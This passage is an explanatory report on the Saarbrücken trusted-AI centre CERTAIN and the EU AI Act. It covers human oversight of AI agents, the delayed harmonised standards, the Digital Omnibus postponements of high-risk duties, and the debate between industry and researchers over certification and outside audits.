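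AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make oversight even harder. If an agent handles dozens of emails an hour, approving each one defeats the purpose of having it, and a monthly review may come too late. Baum, Kiener and colleagues propose that the user set rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, then inspect what the agent did and revise the instructions. They argue that this can fit Article 14, but they think current agents probably do not meet the technical conditions for this approach. If these conditions are necessary for effective oversight and cannot be met, they think companies should postpone high-risk uses.

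Other researchers have begun to use the four conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and theories of work design, compares its advice for interface designers with these conditions and finds that the two largely agree.

### Practical help for companies

In June 2025, DFKI announced that CERTAIN was developing a modular training programme on the AI Act for people who develop, operate or evaluate AI systems. It would cover risk management, transparency, fairness and technical robustness. DFKI described the modules as a foundation for later specialised training and certification. A limited search found no sign that the programme had started by September 2026, when CERTAIN's latest news was about conferences and public events. DFKI helped organise an online certificate course on responsible AI in November 2026 with five other German AI centres,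 but this was not CERTAIN's programme (BIFOLD's *2026 Certificate Course Responsible AI*).

The centre's position on labels is unclear. Its stated goals include defining trust labels, and Meyer-Vitali mentions labels as one possible use of test methods. Yet according to the June 2025 announcement, CERTAIN "does not create labels, but real orientation". The centre may want to help define labels without awarding them, but it has not explained this.

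For ethical questions, companies can use Z-Inspection, an assessment process CERTAIN is affiliated with. Assessors can use it at different stages of a system's life. With the CV tool, they might consider an applicant with a long career break and find a tension between the employer's wish for speed and the applicant's interest in being considered fairly. Companies could use such a scenario in their risk analysis under Article 9, though it would not produce a test score. The process is available under a licence that permits non-commercial use. CERTAIN does not mention any assessments of its own in its description of the affiliation.

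CERTAIN addressed local companies directly on 23 October 2025, when it hosted an evening on Trusted AI in Saarbrücken with the innovation hub East Side Fab. The programme consisted of a legal, an industrial and a start-up talk, followed by a panel discussion (CERTAIN's *Recap of “Trusted AI im Saarland” Event*). The legal speaker was Christina Ziegler-Kiefer of the law firm reuschlaw. Ziegler-Kiefer (2025), in *Trusted AI*, advised companies to take four steps:

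1. Find out which products and services the Act covers, and their risk class.
2. Clarify the company's role, for example as provider or deployer.
3. Compare current practice with the requirements and close the gaps, through technical measures, internal rules and contracts.
4. Keep monitoring products, internal processes and changes in the law.

She explained that a company that only uses a general-purpose model is usually a deployer, so the duties for model providers do not apply to it, though it may have other duties depending on the use. She also suggested an inventory of AI systems, a review board for new ones and staff training under the Act's AI literacy duty, which the EU has since changed.

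Lukas Bieringer of QuantPi, a Saarbrücken company that tests AI, presented an example of a technical test on a language model that answers questions about the approval of communications equipment. The customer supplied 2,475 questions with expected answers. The test altered the questions, for instance by inserting random characters or translating them into French and back, and scored the model's answers against the expected ones. According to Bieringer's slides, companies then struggle to justify what score is good enough and to show that the metric reflects the legal requirement, two questions that Meyer-Vitali's overview had also left open.

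Companies that want hands-on help will mostly find it elsewhere at DFKI. Philipp Slusallek, CERTAIN's founding director, says on DFKI's *Trustworthy AI* page that the Innovation and Quality Centre (IQZ) in Kaiserslautern gives companies practical quality testing, advice and training. CERTAIN, he says, connects researchers across Europe, does basic research on methods and develops ethical guidelines.

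DFKI runs the IQZ with MISSION KI, an initiative that the federal ministry for digital affairs and transport launched to develop efficient test standards for AI. For MISSION KI, DFKI is working on one platform that recommends ways to make a system more trustworthy during development, and another that measures trustworthiness with technical tools. It plans to test the methods on five medical applications. DFKI names MISSION KI, VDE and the inspection organisation TÜV as partners of CERTAIN, so the centre's research could reach companies through them.

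Another DFKI project, CRAI, is for small and medium-sized companies that lack the money or expertise to deal with the Act alone. The companies work with researchers and regulators on prototypes and practical guidelines, and the regulators learn where the rules cause difficulty. CRAI also plans a platform with training materials, evaluation tools and certified AI models.

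## 2025 and 2026: late standards, an amended law and CERTAIN's policy work

The harmonised standards for the AI Act should have answered many of the questions that CERTAIN's guidance left open, such as how a company chooses a measure of bias. The European Commission first wanted them by April 2025, the month Meyer-Vitali published his overview. In June 2025 it extended the deadline to August, but CEN and CENELEC missed that date too, according to European Parliament Research. The EU then postponed the duties for high-risk systems. In 2025 and 2026, CERTAIN promoted European certification, mostly at events, and took few public positions on the law.

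### Why the standards are late

According to DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of its information technology committee, the experts working on the AI Act still had considerable difficulty reaching consensus and could not meet the Commission's deadline. The committee's work on European standards for data spaces, cybersecurity and digital product passports moved faster, although the product passports were also controversial. A general shortage of capacity therefore can't fully explain the delay.

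DIN does not name the disputed points, but they may include the ethical and social disagreements that Meyer-Vitali described. Consensus is also slow by design, as the public usually has four months to object to a draft standard before DIN adopts it.

The number of projects increased the workload. In 2024, the German joint committee that mirrors JTC 21 set up four working groups, on foundations and conformity, data, trustworthiness, and applications. The groups met 35 times in 2025, and the committee itself met eight times. None of the heads DIN names for the committee or its working groups sits on CERTAIN's boards, though the centre's researchers could still be ordinary members.

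In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that the AI standards no longer need a formal vote after a positive enquiry. Normally, national members comment and vote on a draft in the enquiry, then hold a formal vote on the final text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the change exceptional and temporary. JTC 21 will address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it will start preparing as soon as the first is published. A known flaw could therefore stay in the first version, and companies may have to revise their procedures soon after setting them up.

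By late October 2026, EN 18286 on quality management was still the only standard that the Commission had cited for the Act. Two other important drafts had at least reached the enquiry:

- Risk management: JTC 21's draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to the national members in May 2026.
- Cybersecurity: the enquiry began on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, an entry in an online catalogue of standards, gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

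Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's information site on quality and standards, counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The published ones include technical reports, such as one on environmentally sustainable AI, and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. These two documents don't explain how a provider can meet Articles 9 to 15.

The company with the CV-ranking tool can therefore base its quality management on a cited standard, but it still has to work out its own tests for bias, accuracy and human oversight. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027 and the Commission is equally quick, providers could use it well before the new deadlines. The outlook for the other subjects is less certain.

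### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. In its recitals, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, legislators explain that late standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They postponed the requirements for high-risk systems as follows:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
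|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

When Meyer-Vitali described the timetable in April 2025, only the original dates existed. A company that still plans by them would prepare an Annex III system 16 months early and an AI-based medical device a year early. Preparing early is mostly harmless, and some companies may want the extra time. The larger risk is that companies set up procedures before the relevant standards exist and then have to change them.

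The postponement also lets more systems escape the requirements, at least for a while. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. If the software company first sells its CV-ranking tool to private employers in November 2027, for example, it can continue to sell the unchanged tool in 2028 without a conformity assessment. Under the original timetable, a tool launched that late would have needed one.

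The Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized enterprises use a simplified quality management system, which was previously open only to microenterprises. The Commission must also publish guidelines for makers of AI-based products by 1 August 2027 and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. Companies will be able to use these documents even where standards are still missing.

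The duty on AI literacy applies to many more organisations, because it covers providers and deployers of all AI systems. They originally had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but now they have to take measures to support AI literacy. Legislators justified the change by saying that the strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened small ones. An employer that offers a sensible course probably meets the new duty even if some employees learn little from it.

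These changes affect the training programme that DFKI announced for CERTAIN in June 2025, when companies still expected the main duties to start in August 2026. Companies now have less reason to buy training quickly, but CERTAIN has time to base its modules on the finished standards, and the people who develop and assess high-risk systems will still need the same knowledge. Under the Omnibus, the Commission and the member states are also meant to support AI literacy, for instance by offering training. That could bring public money to a centre like CERTAIN or create free courses that compete with its own. There seem to be no figures on how demand has developed.

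Demand for certification is likely to change less. The Omnibus continues to let providers of most Annex III systems assess their own systems, so they would still buy an outside certificate mainly to convince customers. Makers of regulated products more often need a notified body, and the Omnibus lets organisations that already certify products such as medical devices use a single procedure to apply for notified-body status under both product law and the AI Act. Manufacturers should therefore be less likely to have to hire two notified bodies, an outcome DIN and DKE had feared.

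### Bitkom's case for simpler, international standards

Bitkom, an association of more than 2,200 companies in the digital economy, called for postponing the rules for both groups of high-risk systems by at least 24 months in its 2025 position paper, *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen*. The Omnibus postponed them by 16 months for one group and 12 for the other.

Bitkom also objects to the content of the drafts. It considers many of them too detailed and criticises the choice of "homegrown European standards" over established international ones. In its view, quality management should build on ISO 9001, the general international standard, or on ISO/IEC 42001, the one for AI. Risk management should build on ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894, and conformity assessment entirely on the documents of CASCO, the ISO committee for that subject. Bitkom also wants JTC 21 to run fewer projects and cover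 only what the Act requires.

The argument is convincing for companies that already have certified management systems. Bitkom counts 1.25 million facilities worldwide with an ISO 9001 certificate, and a company with a certified system would much rather add some AI checks to it than build a second one. Companies that export also benefit if they can follow the same standard everywhere. DIN's information technology committee similarly gives international standards the highest priority and supports European projects only where Europe has a proven need of its own.

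The AI Act arguably creates such a need. A company uses ISO 9001 mainly to satisfy its customers, but the customer for a CV-ranking tool is the employer, while the Act is also meant to protect the applicants. The Commission had already found that ISO/IEC 42001 did not match Article 17. Less detail would also make it harder for engineers to turn the Act's broad terms into tests. Bitkom's wish to avoid duplicate systems is easier to meet, because the Act allows manufacturers to include AI in their existing quality management under product law. The Omnibus clarifies how this works in conformity assessments.

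Judging by their main publications on the Act, CERTAIN's researchers have not answered Bitkom directly, but those publications are relevant to the dispute. Meyer-Vitali refers to ISO/IEC 23894 and calls for general criteria with additions for each field, both of which are compatible with Bitkom's ideas. However, Langer and colleagues' warning about vague standards supports making them more detailed, at least on human oversight. The centre itself advocates European standards but does not say how far they should differ from international ones.

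### The Weizenbaum Institute's case for outside control

Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) worry that the standards route gives companies too much power. In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper for Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, they argue that standards bodies make legal and ethical decisions without democratic legitimacy, and that neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard the Commission has requested. They say large international companies do much of the committee work because they can afford to. Civil society groups and academics often have only observer status, and European interest groups can comment but not vote.

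A complainant made similar accusations to the European Ombudsman, saying that big technology companies prevail in JTC 21 and that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish who the committee's members are and whose interests they represent. The committee's minutes are not public either. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry, and on 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission for more transparency.

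However, CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. JTC 21's Task Group Inclusiveness also tries to widen participation, and its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) keeps outside groups informed about the work. But a group can take part without having much influence, and outsiders can't check how strong the companies' position is unless there is a public list of members.

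Berendt and colleagues also object to self-assessment, which the Act allows even in areas such as employment and law enforcement, where mistakes can seriously affect people's rights. They give two examples of harm that internal checks failed to reveal: a welfare fraud system in Rotterdam that disproportionately targeted people on low incomes, and the software company Workday's tool for screening job applicants in the United States.

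The Workday example is weaker than Berendt and colleagues suggest. They write that the system "was conditionally certified to have had a disparate impact", but according to the article they cite, a court conditionally certified an age discrimination claim, which lets the claim proceed on behalf of a group. The court had not found that the tool discriminated. The Rotterdam case supports their point better, though one failure can't show how often internal checks fail.

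Berendt and colleagues want Germany to press the Commission to use its power under Article 43 and make outside audits mandatory for all high-risk systems, before and after sale. Because systems and their surroundings change, they want auditors to return periodically, as in vehicle inspections, and a central register to collect the results. They acknowledge that an outside audit can't guarantee safety, but they expect independent experts to find more problems than a provider with an interest in the result. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could profit from such a rule. That is a reason to ask for evidence on costs and benefits, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

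Outside audits also depend on good standards. Like the provider, an auditor examining the CV-ranking tool has to decide which measure of bias is right and how large a gap is acceptable. If the standards don't specify these, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

CERTAIN's published views overlap with the institute's on repeated testing, which Meyer-Vitali had called for seven months earlier. But he relies more on automated checks than on returning auditors, and he does not call for mandatory outside audits of all high-risk systems. DFKI argues for CERTAIN on its website by saying that regulation alone does not create trust and that AI also needs "verifiable guarantees". A provider could supply such guarantees itself, so this position is compatible with both self-assessment and outside audits.

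### CERTAIN's policy work

At Hannover Messe 2025, CERTAIN gave technical demonstrations and promoted a proposal for a "CERN for AI", a European AI centre modelled on the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The centre would bring together research, industry and politics to establish European standards for Trusted AI. CERTAIN also argued there for European certification procedures, and DFKI described close collaboration with VDE and TÜV as a key part of this effort.

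The comparison with CERN works better for research than for standards. A joint laboratory could develop test methods and try them out on a scale that no single institute can afford. But those methods would carry a presumption of conformity only if they were part of a cited standard. CERTAIN did not explain how the new centre would relate to CEN and CENELEC, or who would pay for it.

On 21 July 2025, Jeanne Dillschneider visited Slusallek, Baum and Berger at DFKI. In its report on the meeting, CERTAIN introduces her as coming from the law firm reuschlaw and mentions no political office, although it describes the visit as a link between "political vision" and technical expertise. Dillschneider opposed weakening the AI Act. She suggested practical help instead:

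- quick checks with which companies can find out their risk class and whether they comply
- regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under real conditions with the authorities involved
- more support for European AI business models
- cybersecurity standards from the outset, especially for the large computing centres known as gigafactories

The quick check resembles the initial check that the first German standardisation roadmap recommended in 2020. The Act already provides for sandboxes, and each member state should have at least one operating by August 2027. The call not to weaken the Act came from Dillschneider. CERTAIN reported it approvingly but concluded only that trustworthy AI needs technical excellence and the right institutional conditions. The meeting took place a year before the Omnibus became law, so her remarks did not address the final text.

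CERTAIN's main policy event was the second Trusted AI Day, on 5 February 2026. Jürgen Barke, Saarland's economics minister, opened it with Slusallek and praised the state's cooperation between companies, researchers and foreign partners. Barke's ministry had helped fund the project that set up CERTAIN, so his praise is not independent. Baum then reported on the centre's progress.

Three guests gave the main talks. Antoine Gautier of QuantPi spoke about testing AI systems in practice, and Raouf Kerkouche of the French research institute Inria about privacy in large language models. The third talk, on secure and transparent AI, came from BSI. The programme, *2nd Trusted AI Day*, lists Vera Sikes as the speaker, but CERTAIN's *Recap of “2nd Trusted AI Day”* names Matthias Heck, who presumably replaced her.

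The two panels connected CERTAIN with people who write standards or test against them. Meyer-Vitali moderated a technical discussion that included Sarah Sterz, Maximilian Poretschkin of Fraunhofer IAIS and Bertrand Braunschweig of the European Trustworthy AI Association. Braunschweig has co-edited the European standard on AI risk management, whose draft went to enquiry three months later. Gautier also contributes to several standards committees. Slusallek's panel on implementation included Mathias Sander of TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of certification companies that develops test methods for AI.

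Such contacts could help CERTAIN's research reach JTC 21, but there is no sign that the panels produced a joint proposal. In its recap, CERTAIN says that the talks and panels covered how to put the AI Act into practice and that the day led to new collaborations, but it names none. The EU was negotiating the Omnibus at the time, yet the recap contains no view on whether to postpone the duties. Slusallek's published statement was more general, calling trust "the key currency" for the successful use of AI in Europe.

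On 27 May 2026, Baum discussed AI and journalism at Presseclub Saar, a press club in Saarbrücken, including how AI affects the quality of information and trust in the media. Two days later, CERTAIN held an evening on AI and authoritarianism with Saarland's agency for civic education and two other partners, covering state surveillance and the manipulation of public opinion. Earlier events had covered AI in schools and in health care, and in December 2025 the centre showed the feature film *Companion* at the university. These events serve CERTAIN's goal of informing the public but offer little direct help with compliance.

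The third Trusted AI Day returned to regulation on 22 October 2026, eight days after the citation of EN 18286 took effect. In its announcement, *3rd Trusted AI Day*, CERTAIN asked how much control AI needs in practice, how businesses and institutions receive research findings, and which future rules companies will face. CERTAIN's event archive, *See what happened*, shows that the day was planned to be entirely in German. The choice of language and the announcement's emphasis on Saarland suggest a more regional audience than in February, when panellists came from the Netherlands and France. A limited search found neither a list of speakers nor a report on the discussions.

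CERTAIN's home page and event archive contain no formal position on the Omnibus, but they would not necessarily record comments that Baum, Slusallek or Schramowski may have made in a consultation, before a parliament or in the press. The closest published view is the advice of Baum, Kiener and colleagues to postpone some high-risk uses of AI agents. That advice is about when companies should use the technology and does not imply support for delaying the law.
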